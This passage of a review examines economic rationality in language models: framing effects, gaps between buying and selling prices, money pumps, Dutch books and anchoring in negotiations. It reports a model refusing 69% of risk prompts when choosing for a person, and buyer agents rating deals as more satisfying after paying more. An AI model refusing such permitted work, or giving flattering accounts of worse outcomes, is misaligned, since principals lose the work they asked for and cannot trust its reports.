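| Trade route | 82% | 88% | −6 |
| Career change | 42% | 87% | −46 |

Both the size and the direction of the effect depended on the story. A French version of the border dispute gave a gap of 15 points instead of 42. The championship result may partly reflect good sense, since the team was level in the gain version but 15 points behind with two minutes left in the loss version, when a coach has reason to take risks. On that scenario, o3 shifted almost as much as GPT-4o, and Claude's thinking mode made little difference. But when Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation, GPT-4o and o3 always answered that the options were equally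 good.

Differences in expected value may explain why Payne's results differ from those of Ge and colleagues. In each of Ge and colleagues' pairs, one gamble had a higher expected payoff, so a model could choose by calculating. In Payne's scenarios, the options have equal expected values, so a model has to choose on some other basis. By Payne's count, o3 calculated the expected values correctly in about 85% of its answers to the military scenarios, but the wording still influenced its choices.

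The same explanation fits a test of advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 high-stakes decisions in health, finance, education and careers, and law, with the odds stated either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of failure. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. Their answers changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, compared with about 7% when three of the models answered an identical prompt twice. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often, in 63.3% of cases, but GPT-5 did so in 33.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues found steady, changed its answer in 32.6%. Most of the prompts did not say how much each outcome was worth to the person, so arithmetic alone could not determine the answer.

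Only 0.63% of cases went all the way from yes to no or back. The commonest change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. (Stating both probabilities removed most of the effect.)

### Differences between model families

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a vote on survival. Anyone who picks A survives, and anyone who picks B dies unless at least half of the voters pick B. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers when the prompt described the vote roughly this way. They chose B in 68.8% when it said that everyone survives if most people choose B, and that B-voters die if most choose A. The share of B answers rose from 0 to 100% for the three Mistral models, but only from 25 to 35% for the three DeepSeek models.

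Some of the shift may have been reasonable, because this was a coordination problem and the wording could also change what a voter expects the others to do. In an exploratory comparison, the gap between the two wordings was about 76 points in answers without visible thinking and 25 points in answers with it. The two groups may have contained different models, though, so thinking may not explain why the second gap was smaller.

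The newest models in these studies are much steadier on plain gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens, and estimated the sure amount at which each model switched. They then rewrote the prompt in 37 ways that kept its meaning. When the most variable fifth of the versions is excluded, the switching point of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did not move, and that of Gemini 3.8 Flash moved by 0.004 tokens. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, with a range of 0.86 tokens on a gamble worth 10 on average.

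Mikaelson and colleagues describe rewrites, such as "5 in 10 times" in place of "50% chance", that do not turn gains into losses, and they expect that models do show gain-loss framing effects. They attribute the steadiness to newer models increasingly just calculating the expected value, which is the same however the question is worded. Steadiness also depended on whether the scenario made clear which rule to apply. Models' choices hardly changed when a prompt stated a firm consequence, such as a bridge closing below some threshold. They changed several times as much in some scenarios that left open whether to maximise a quantity or be careful with it. This fits the results on tied options and open-ended advice, and it suggests that wording has most influence where the choice cannot be settled by calculation.

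### From a vignette to a deal

A seller's agent with a firm offer faces a similar choice, since accepting is safe and holding out is a gamble. Suppose the item cost 30 dollars, the list price is 60 and a buyer offers 50. If the agent waits, it has an even chance of getting 60 or 30, for an average of 45. Relative to the cost, accepting means a sure profit of 20 and waiting means an even chance of a profit of 30 or nothing. Relative to the list price, accepting means a sure shortfall of 10 and waiting means an even chance of a shortfall of 0 or 30. An agent with the human pattern could accept under the first description and wait under the second, and waiting would cost its principal 5 dollars on average.

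None of these studies measured a loss of that sort. In the disease problem and in Payne's scenarios, the options have equal expected values, so switching between them doesn't change the average outcome. The tests show that wording can move a choice between options of similar worth, but not how much worse an option could be before a model stopped choosing it, which determines how much a principal could lose. The tests also had no counterparty choosing the wording to make a profit. The models answered each version in a separate conversation, and an agent that met both descriptions in one negotiation might notice that they were equivalent.

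Payne's merger scenario is the closest match to a deal. In it, the safe option was to accept an offer, the moderate one was to counter and the risky one was to make a demand. The framing gap was close to zero, and no model ever made the demand. GPT-4o and Claude with thinking were slightly more cautious under loss wording, the reverse of the human pattern. The 79-point gap for Llama 4 Maverick and the 81-point gap in the championship game are therefore not a sound basis for predicting how an agent will bargain.

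An agent's attitude to risk can also change with details that most vignettes leave out. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth 10 dollars on average, but at 10 million it would give up about 8% of the expected value for certainty. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were more cautious with a person's tokens than with their own, which matters for an agent that spends a principal's money. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 69% of the time when choosing for a person, although its predecessor, Opus 5, refused none of the same prompts. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent. A more useful test for a developer is to run the actual model and prompt with the same offer worded both as a gain and as a loss.

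## Conflicting prices and probabilities for the same thing

An agent that trades has to estimate values and probabilities, such as the most its principal would pay for a hotel room or the chance that a share price will rise. Researchers can check these estimates against each other without knowing the right answers. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 50% chance, at least one figure is wrong. Prices can conflict in the same way, and the size of the conflict can be measured by the money a counterparty could make from it.

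### Buying and selling prices

People usually ask for more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. Economists call this the endowment effect. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found the reverse in language models. In one prompt, they told the model that it had just received a new item, such as a coffee mug, notebook, umbrella or raffle ticket, and asked for the lowest price it would accept. In another, they told it that it did not own the item and asked for the highest price it would pay. Across all the items, Qwen3-4B's selling price averaged $5.17 and its buying price averaged $7.89.

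As with the concert ticket described earlier, the direction of the gap between an agent's buying and selling prices matters more than its size. An agent that will pay up to 10 dollars for a mug and sell one for as little as 6 loses 4 dollars each time a counterparty sells it the mug and buys it back at those prices.

An agent that will pay at most 6 dollars for a mug and won't sell it for less than 10 only misses good trades. If the mug is worth 8 dollars to its principal, the agent gives up a dollar when it refuses to buy at 7, and another when it refuses to sell at 9. People who show the endowment effect have this problem. Qwen3-4B has a more dangerous one because its average buying price is higher than its average selling price. An agent that traded at those prices would lose 2.72 dollars in each round of buying and selling.

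Tak and colleagues suspected that the model took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted, so they tried two other selling prompts. Qwen3-4B asked for $3.84 when the prompt said it had bought the item and now wanted to get rid of it, and $4.13 when the item was a gift that somebody else wanted to buy. The reason for selling affected the price, but no version raised it to the buying price. They also suggest that training for helpfulness makes models consider what is fair to the other side. This fits the data if fairness means generosity, since a generous trader sells low and buys high, but a belief in one fair price would have produced the same price in both roles.

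Qwen3-4B showed this gap even with its thinking mode on, although models with thinking on satisfied the axioms of rational choice more often in the same study than models without it. Prompts that told Qwen3-4B to feel sad or disgusted changed both prices, but the buying price remained higher.

The test used only open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, so it is weak evidence about the large commercial models that a firm would be more likely to use as agents. The models also named their prices in separate conversations, and nobody traded with them. An agent that could see in its records that it had just paid 10 dollars for the mug might well refuse to sell it for 6.

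A similar conflict can arise between choosing and pricing. The forum post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes a test with pairs of gambles, in which one had the better chance of winning and the other had the bigger prize. In separate calls, models stated which gamble they preferred and what they would sell each one for. They tended to choose the safer gamble but put the higher price on the riskier one. They made few mistakes when one gamble was plainly better, so the conflict does not come from a general inability to compare gambles.

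An agent could lose money if it prefers the safe gamble but values it at 4 dollars and the risky one at 5. A counterparty could sell it the risky gamble for 5 dollars, swap that for the safe one, which the agent prefers, and then buy the safe one back for 4, leaving the agent a dollar poorer. This works only if the agent would pay about as much to buy a gamble as it would ask to sell it, and the test covered only selling prices.

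### Two ways to ask about the same offer

A shopping agent often has only a short description of what its user wants, and has to estimate how much each option is worth to them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates are consistent with each other. They asked six models two types of question. In item questions, they described a flight, apartment or hotel room without its price and asked for the most the user would pay. In comparison questions, they described two priced offers and asked how much the price of one would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

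The answers to the two types of question should agree. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to 400 dollars for flight X and up to 500 for flight Y. If X costs 300 and Y costs 350, the user would gain 100 dollars from X and 150 from Y, so the price of Y could rise by 50 before the user stopped preferring it. In general, if the user values the flights at *U*(X) and *U*(Y) and they cost *p* and *q*, the price of Y could rise by

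[*U*(Y) − *q*] − [*U*(X) − *p*].

If the model instead answers that Y would have to become 20 dollars cheaper, its answers conflict by 70 dollars. A booking system that relied on item questions would choose Y, and one that relied on comparison questions would choose X.

Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and looked for a set of values that would reproduce the average answers. They did this separately for nine groups of questions, each combining one product with one description of a user. For five of the six models, no set of values fitted any of the nine groups. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the test ruled out consistent values in only four groups, but this probably doesn't mean the model was consistent. Its answers about hotels were further from any consistent set than those of any other model, and conflicts are harder to establish when answers vary a lot from one call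 to the next.

The table shows the typical error remaining after the best fit, as a percentage of the offers' prices. The last column gives the number of comparisons, out of 48, in which answers to the two types of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 4 |
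| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 1 |

An error of 2% on a flight may not matter much to a traveller, but an error of about 100 dollars on a hotel room does. However, the hotel questions used only three rooms at three prices, so the difference between products may come from the design. Conflicts in the dollar amounts were much more common than opposite choices. The two estimates differed by more than chance would explain in 41 of the 48 comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8 and in 40 for GPT-5.5. These conflicts may not matter if an agent only has to pick the better offer, but they will if it uses the same numbers to decide how high to bid.

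Ford and colleagues also compared models' answers to a direct question about two offers with their answers to a chain of questions through an intermediate offer. Conflicting answers resemble a money pump. Suppose an agent would pay 100 dollars to upgrade from a basic flight to a good one, but values the two halves of the upgrade at 40 and 45 dollars. A counterparty could sell it the whole upgrade for 100 dollars and buy it back in two halves for 85. The direct answer and the chain differed by more than chance in 6% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, but they rarely favoured opposite offers. In a small extra test, splitting a change into 8 or 16 steps produced larger errors on average than splitting it into two.

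Part of the conflict could come from the test's assumption that a dollar is worth the same to the user however much they have already spent. A user with a tight budget would violate that assumption without being inconsistent. People also answer such questions inconsistently, and Ford and colleagues did not ask any people the same questions, so a principal who delegates to one of these models may be no worse off than one who decides without it.

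### Prices inferred from choices

Some agents only choose between options and never state a price, but their choices still imply one. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between hotel rooms in 240 pairs. The rooms cost between 1,600 and 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night and differed in the view, the floor, the minibar, the cancellation terms, and whether the guest got a smartphone and access to the hotel's club. Reusens and colleagues then estimated how strongly each feature and each extra dollar affected the choices. A feature's implied price is the price increase that cancels out its appeal.

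By this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay 849 Hong Kong dollars for club access, GPT-4o 1,349 and Llama 3.3 70B 1,874. An earlier study of human guests put the figure at 437. A model could differ from people and still be consistent, since it could have its own stable preferences. The more relevant test for a trading agent is whether its implied prices stay the same when the rooms are unchanged.

The models' implied prices often changed when the same choice was presented differently. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the order of the two rooms in each pair, Llama's implied price for a harbour view fell from 511 to 193, so an extra charge of 300 would look worth paying in one order and too expensive in the other. They also reworded the prompt in three ways. Gemini's implied prices changed little, GPT-4o's changed more, and Llama's varied so much that the range for some features included negative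 prices, as if the model would pay to avoid a view. Giving the prices in US dollars made less difference than the researchers had expected. Several smaller models were too inconsistent to analyse, and Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room.

The length of a description had a large effect on all three models' implied prices. The implied price of club access fell by about half when the prompt no longer mentioned that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails. When the prompt added that famous people kept beautiful boats in the harbour and that guests could watch the sun set over the water, the implied price of the view nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. Some of this is reasonable, because breakfast is worth money and an agent that reads only "access to the hotel club" cannot know that it is included. It is harder to justify paying four times as much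 for a harbour view because the prompt mentions famous boat owners and a sunset.

Implied prices can also mislead. When the prompt said the user was on a business trip and the company would pay for everything, Gemini's implied price for club access rose to 92,562 Hong Kong dollars, almost 29 times the price of the most expensive room. The calculation divides the effect of the feature by the effect of price, so the result can be enormous when price barely affects the agent's choices. The figure does not show that Gemini would have paid that much. When the user was a budget-conscious student, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so its choices implied no price for any feature.

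### What token scores reveal about preferences

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a more direct way to measure a model's preferences. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ).

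Here *u*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If the prompt makes the model answer with just "A" or "B", the odds between the two depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A) / P(B) = exp((*u*_A − *u*_B)/τ).

At a temperature of 1, a gap of 2 makes A about 7.4 times as likely as B.

Economists have long used the same formula for human choices. They assume that a person attaches a utility to each option, random noise shifts the utilities a little, and the person takes the option with the highest resulting utility. Economists have to estimate these utilities from many choices, but a researcher can read an open model's scores directly and treat them as utilities. Scores are not available for most of the commercial models, so Buchanan and Foster asked those models each question 20 to 50 times and used the share of each answer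 instead.

The match between the formulas does not show that a model has coherent preferences. Any set of scores, even a meaningless one, ranks the options in a single prompt. Coherent preferences also require the rankings from different prompts to be consistent with each other. Buchanan and Foster tested this on twelve models by offering them investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. A test score of 1 means a model fully satisfied the axiom.

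| Axiom | What it requires | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Favour A over C after favouring A over B and B over C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Completeness | Answer with one of the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
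| Indifference to position | Choose equally often between two identical portfolios | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between A and B when a worse C joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Circular preferences, which make the classic money pump possible, were rare. Eleven of the models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, and the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.857. (The paper's summary incorrectly gives 0.957 as the lowest score.) An agent in real use might do worse, because Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results before looking for cycles. A shopping agent normally sees a list once, in one order, so an item's position could decide some close comparisons and create cycles that the averaging removed.

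Position strongly affected choices between identical options. When both labels referred to the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, meaning they gave one label more than 95% of the probability. This bias is harmless when the options are identical, but it can cost money when they are only close, such as when two sellers offer the same printer and one charges 3 dollars more.

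Under the last axiom, an agent that is evenly split between two portfolios should remain evenly split between them when a third, worse than both, is added. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 0.5, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of three, from 50:50 to 75:25. GPT-4o scored 0.301, which corresponds to a factor of more than five. A seller could exploit this by listing a bad product next to the one it wants to sell.

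These last two measures are a poor guide to which model is safest because both depend on the size of a model's scores. Llama 3.1 8B did best on both, but its scores responded to the portfolios almost forty times less than those of Gemma 4 31B, which did worst on independence. A model whose scores barely change from one portfolio to another can show little bias on these measures, but it would be a bad investor for other reasons.

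All twelve models answered immediately with a single token, so the results may not hold for models that reason before answering. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B toward a chosen attitude to risk almost removed the position effect, so the effect is not a fixed property of a model.

### The money pump index

A transitivity score counts cycles but doesn't measure how much money they would cost. Economists measure this with the money pump index, which Echenique and colleagues proposed in 2011 for household shopping records. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) illustrates it with a shopper who buys one basket of goods for 11 dollars when a second basket would have cost 8. After prices change, the shopper buys the second basket for 9 dollars when the first would have cost 7. Each time, the shopper passed up a cheaper basket, which suggests a preference for the one they bought,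 so the two purchases contradict each other.

A trader could have bought each basket while it was cheap, for 8 and 7 dollars, and sold it to the shopper at the price the shopper actually paid, 9 and 11. The trader would have made 5 dollars from 20 dollars of spending, so the index for this cycle is 0.25. For a cycle of any length, the formula is

index = Σₖ *p*ₖ · (*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₊₁) / Σₖ *p*ₖ · *x*ₖ,

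where *x*ₖ is the basket bought at prices *p*ₖ, *x*ₖ₊₁ is the next basket in the cycle, and the last basket leads back to the first. The top line adds up how much more the shopper spent each time than the next basket would have cost, and the bottom line is total spending. The index for a whole shopping record is the mean or median over all its cycles.

*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares the money pump index with the Houtman-Maks index, which is the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with one another. Two shoppers who each have one cycle in their choices could get the same Houtman-Maks score, but their money pump indices would be very different if one cycle exposed its shopper to a ruinous loss and the other to a trivial one.

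The money pump index is hard to compute for long records because the number of possible cycles grows extremely fast. Among 25 purchases, there are more than a trillion cycles of length ten alone. Kader instead sampled cycles in a way that still estimates the correct average, and tested the method on the grocery purchases of 396 households. A firm could apply the same calculation to a purchasing agent, since the agent's order history already contains the prices and quantities. The firm would have to check that its needs had not changed between orders, or an ordinary change of plan would count as a mistake.

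### Guaranteed profit from stated probabilities

Probabilities can conflict as well as prices, and the corresponding measure is the profit from a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, computed this profit for 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They started with 14 logically connected events about a stock's return on the next trading day. The return had to fall in one of four ranges, and each event was one of these ranges or a combination of them, such as "the return is below zero". They showed a model the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability of each event in a new conversation.

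They then treated each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the event happens. An imaginary trader can buy or sell any of the tickets at these prices. Write *p*ᵢ for the stated probability of event *i* and *b*ᵢ for the number of tickets the trader buys, with a negative number for tickets sold. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens under outcome *j*, and 0 if it does not. The trader's profit under outcome *j* is

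Σᵢ *b*ᵢ (*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ).

The trader cannot know which outcome will occur, so only the profit in the worst case is guaranteed. The measure is the largest guaranteed profit available from a total stake of one ticket:

profit = max over *b* of [ min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ (*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between one standard deviation below zero and zero, and 0.3833 that it would fall between zero and one standard deviation above. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 for the whole range. A ticket on the whole range is therefore overpriced relative to tickets on its two parts, so the trader buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole.

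| Return falls in | Lower part pays | Upper part pays | Trader owes on the whole | Net payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower part | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Upper part | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payouts always cancel, so the trader keeps the difference in the ticket prices, which is (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.0111, just over a cent per dollar staked. To remove the conflict, the model would have to change at least one of its probabilities by at least this amount. Raising each part by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by the same amount makes the parts add up to the whole.

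A profit of zero means that the probabilities are consistent, but they can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that was certain every stock would rise by 150% tomorrow would offer no Dutch book, even though it would lose its bets.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the ranking by consistency was close to the ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. This suggests that a firm could use the measure to compare forecasting models before it knows how the forecasts turn out. It does not show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate. The training data for some of the models may also have included the actual stock returns, which would affect their accuracy scores.

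Andrews and Sarkar ran their more detailed tests on GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the 15 models. Its errors were not random, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. The errors grew when the questions linked two stocks or several days. They also grew, in some cases about tenfold, when Andrews and Sarkar added a remark from the user that should not have mattered. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a user who said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. A remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% also had a measurable effect.

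An anchor can produce a Dutch book. Suppose a model would give an event and its opposite 50% each, but a mention of 70% pulls both answers up to 55%, for a total of 110%. A trader who sells the model half a ticket on each outcome collects 0.55, pays out 0.50 whatever happens, and keeps 0.05. Optimism about a stock could be a reason to raise the probability of a gain, but the probability of a loss should then fall by the same amount.

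Asking for all 14 probabilities in one conversation removed almost all of the inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar propose rewarding consistency during training, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also bases a training objective on Dutch books.

The models were answering questions with no money at stake, so nobody could have placed these bets. Andrews and Sarkar present the profits as a measure of inconsistency, not as a financial return. To collect the money, a trader would need an agent that offered to both buy and sell at its stated probabilities, on several related events, without comparing its own quotes. A trading fee of half a cent per dollar staked would exceed the average profit against GPT-OSS-120B, but would only slightly reduce the 20 cents available against Mistral Small 3.2.

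## Opening offers as anchors in price negotiations

A seller who opens with a higher price often sells at a higher price. For an agent buying on a principal's behalf, paying more may be reasonable if it learned something true about the seller from the opening price, but is a mistake if the opening pulled its offers up for no good reason.

### What a buyer can learn from a first price

Suppose half the sellers in a market have a cost of 40 dollars and half have a cost of 60. Low-cost sellers open at 70 dollars three times out of four and at 80 otherwise. High-cost sellers do the reverse. A buyer who sees an opening offer of 80 should put the chance of a high cost at 75%, which makes the expected cost 55 dollars. After an opening of 70, the expected cost is 45. The buyer therefore has good reason to offer more after the higher opening, since a seller with a cost of 60 will not accept 50.

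If the buyer's estimate of the cost rises by 15 dollars instead of 10, the extra 5 is anchoring. If the buyer knows that the seller tossed a coin to choose between opening at 70 and 80 dollars, the opening offer carries no information, so any change in the estimate is anchoring.

An opening offer can also move the price without changing what the buyer believes. Suppose the buyer opens at $40 and both sides concede equally until they meet. They settle at $60 if the seller opened at $80, and at $70 if the seller opened at $100. If the higher opening carried no information, this is also anchoring, because the buyer's habit of splitting the difference has cost its principal $10. But a seller who opens at $100 may also bargain harder afterwards, and then even a buyer who ignored the opening might have to pay more.

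### Sellers told to use an anchor

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested anchoring by changing the seller's instructions. They took 161 items from a dataset of Craigslist bargaining, each with a target price for the seller and a lower one for the buyer. Two models bargained over each item twice, with randomly assigned personalities, which gave 322 simulations per condition. (Personality had no measurable effect on anchoring.)

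In the baseline condition, the seller tried to get a higher price. In the anchoring condition, the prompt also explained the anchoring effect to the seller and told it to gain an advantage by opening above its target, without specifying a number. In the warned condition, the prompt also told the buyer what the seller was doing and suggested keeping its own target in mind, countering with a price close to that target, and asking the seller to justify the high price.

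Takenami and colleagues scored each deal with a utility formula. If the buyer's target is *t*, its maximum is *m* and the final price is *p*, the buyer's utility is

*u*(*p*) = (*m* − *p*) / (*m* − *t*).

A buyer's utility is 1 at its target price, 0 at its maximum price and negative above the maximum. A buyer's susceptibility to the anchor is its utility at the baseline price minus its utility at the anchored price.

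The prompt gave the buyer a target price but no maximum, and allowed it to pay more if the item was "really good" or came with perks. Takenami and colleagues set a maximum afterwards, 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's, so a negative score does not mean that a buyer broke its instructions.

For one item, an apartment, the buyer's target was 1,530 dollars and the seller's was 2,550, which puts the buyer's maximum at 2,244. In the baseline run, the seller opened at 2,550 and GPT-4o agreed to pay 2,150, for a utility of 0.13. In the anchoring run, the seller opened at 2,750 and GPT-4o agreed to pay 2,450, for a utility of −0.29. The susceptibility was therefore 0.42, close to GPT-4o's average of 0.38 across all items.

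The table shows the average utility of four buyers. GPT-4o was the seller for the first two and Qwen2.5 for the other two. Takenami and colleagues calculated the losses before rounding.

| Buyer | Baseline | Anchor | Anchor and warning | Loss from anchor | Loss when warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.20 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
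| QwQ | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

The reasoning model o1 got better prices than GPT-4o in every condition, but without a warning it lost just as much to the anchor. QwQ, a reasoning model developed from Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5 even without a warning. With a warning, both reasoning models lost less than their counterparts, and QwQ lost nothing. Two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, lost more than any of these four, at 0.54 and 0.63. All of these models are now well out of date.

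The benefit of the warning is hard to interpret because the warning came with bargaining advice, which Takenami and colleagues did not give to buyers in the baseline condition. A buyer that counters with a price near its target may pay less whether or not the seller uses an anchor.

The apartment conversations also suggest that part of the loss came from the seller's behaviour. The buyer, GPT-4o, countered with 1,530 and then 1,900 dollars in both runs, so the higher opening did not raise its first two offers. The seller's later prices were 2,300 and 2,150 in the baseline run, but 2,650 and 2,450 in the anchoring run. The buyer accepted the third price each time. It may have found 2,450 reasonable because it had seen 2,750, but the seller had also been tougher throughout, perhaps because it was instructed to gain an advantage. The deals also differed slightly, since the seller in the anchoring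 run offered to look into including some utilities and making the lease more flexible.

The averages also give little information about dollar losses, because a dollar affects utility more for some items than for others. For a stool with targets of 13 and 15 dollars, one extra dollar lowers the buyer's utility by 0.71, as much as an extra 510 dollars does for the apartment. GPT-4o's average loss of 0.38 is more usefully read as the anchor raising the price by about 27% of the distance between the two targets.

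After each deal, the models answered a 16-question satisfaction survey designed for human negotiators. GPT-4o's ratings as a buyer rose slightly when the seller used an anchor, for example from 5.30 to 5.42 out of 7 for the negotiating process, even though it paid more. Takenami and colleagues read 50 of the conversations and found higher ratings in 32 of them. They attribute this to the buyer seeing a large concession from a high opening offer as a success, and people's satisfaction can likewise differ from their results. A principal who asks its agent how a negotiation went may therefore hear that it went well even when the agent paid more.

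Buyers can use opening offers too. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), GPT and Gemini models negotiated the sale of a camera, and the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer that learned through training to open very low. In one example, it had a budget of $56 and paid $30 to a seller whose cost was about $23.

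### Why a strong correlation can mislead

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, looked for anchoring in newer models without telling the sellers to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played 100 games against a copy of itself. In every game, the seller spoke first, and the seller's cost and the buyer's value were random numbers, between 20 and 40 for the cost and between 60 and 80 for the value.

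To compare games, Ríos and colleagues rescaled every price *p* by the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v*:

rescaled price = (*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*).

At a rescaled price of 0 the buyer gets the whole surplus, and at 1 the seller does. The rank correlation between rescaled opening offers and final prices was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Ríos and colleagues conclude that better reasoning has not removed the anchoring bias.

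These correlations are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the rescaling alone can produce them. Both prices in a game are rescaled with the same two random numbers. If every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 48, whatever the cost and value, the rescaled prices would still be correlated.

| Seller's cost | Buyer's value | Opening of 50, rescaled | Final price of 48, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
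| 20 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The rescaled prices rise and fall together even though the actual prices never change. Their correlation would be about 0.99 over the full range of costs and values. It would still be nearly 0.8, about the same as Claude's, if the actual prices varied independently of each other, with openings averaging 50, final prices averaging 48, and each having a standard deviation of 2.

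Ríos and colleagues report only the rescaled correlations, so the size of this distortion, which shrinks as the actual openings vary more, is unclear. Their other main finding is that sellers with very different costs tended to open at 50 or another multiple of 5, which suggests that many openings hardly varied. They call this semantic anchoring, meaning that the models choose familiar numbers instead of working out a price from the cost. But the more often sellers open at exactly 50, the less the differences between openings can explain about the final prices.

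Claude's correlation rose from 0.71 to 0.90 when Ríos and colleagues made the output more random by raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which suggests a real connection. If rescaling were the only cause, the extra randomness in the prices should have weakened the correlation. But a real connection may not be anchoring, because a seller who bargains hard will both open high and hold out for more.

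*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) shows how information can produce such a correlation. In the study, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated the quantity and total payment in supply contracts. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product would be high or low. When the buyer made the first offer, the correlation between the first quantity and the final one was 0.91, the same as Gemini's figure for prices.

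Much of that correlation probably reflects differences between the two types of buyer. Buyers who expected high demand opened by asking for about 78 units on average, and those who expected low demand asked for about 42. Both were right to want those amounts and to end up with different contracts, so first and final quantities would be correlated even if the openings influenced no one. The same explanation could apply to the correlation of 0.86 for payments, since larger orders cost more. The models' bargaining styles could also contribute. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, claimed 82 to 92% of the surplus in its first offers. This brought it little advantage against another copy of itself, because the other side bargained the same way.

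### Knowing what the other side wants

If an agent follows the opening price because it knows too little about the other side, giving it more information should make it rely less on that price. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026). Two copies of Qwen3-235B, which writes out its reasoning, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, delivery time, warranty and interior. Random weights determined how much each term mattered to each side. In some conditions, the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities.

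An agent that cares a lot about price should concede on other terms to get a better price. In the 123 deals for a sedan, the weight that either side put on price was only weakly related to the final price. The first price proposed was a strong predictor of it. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents adjusted step by step from the opening price instead of looking for trades that suited their priorities.

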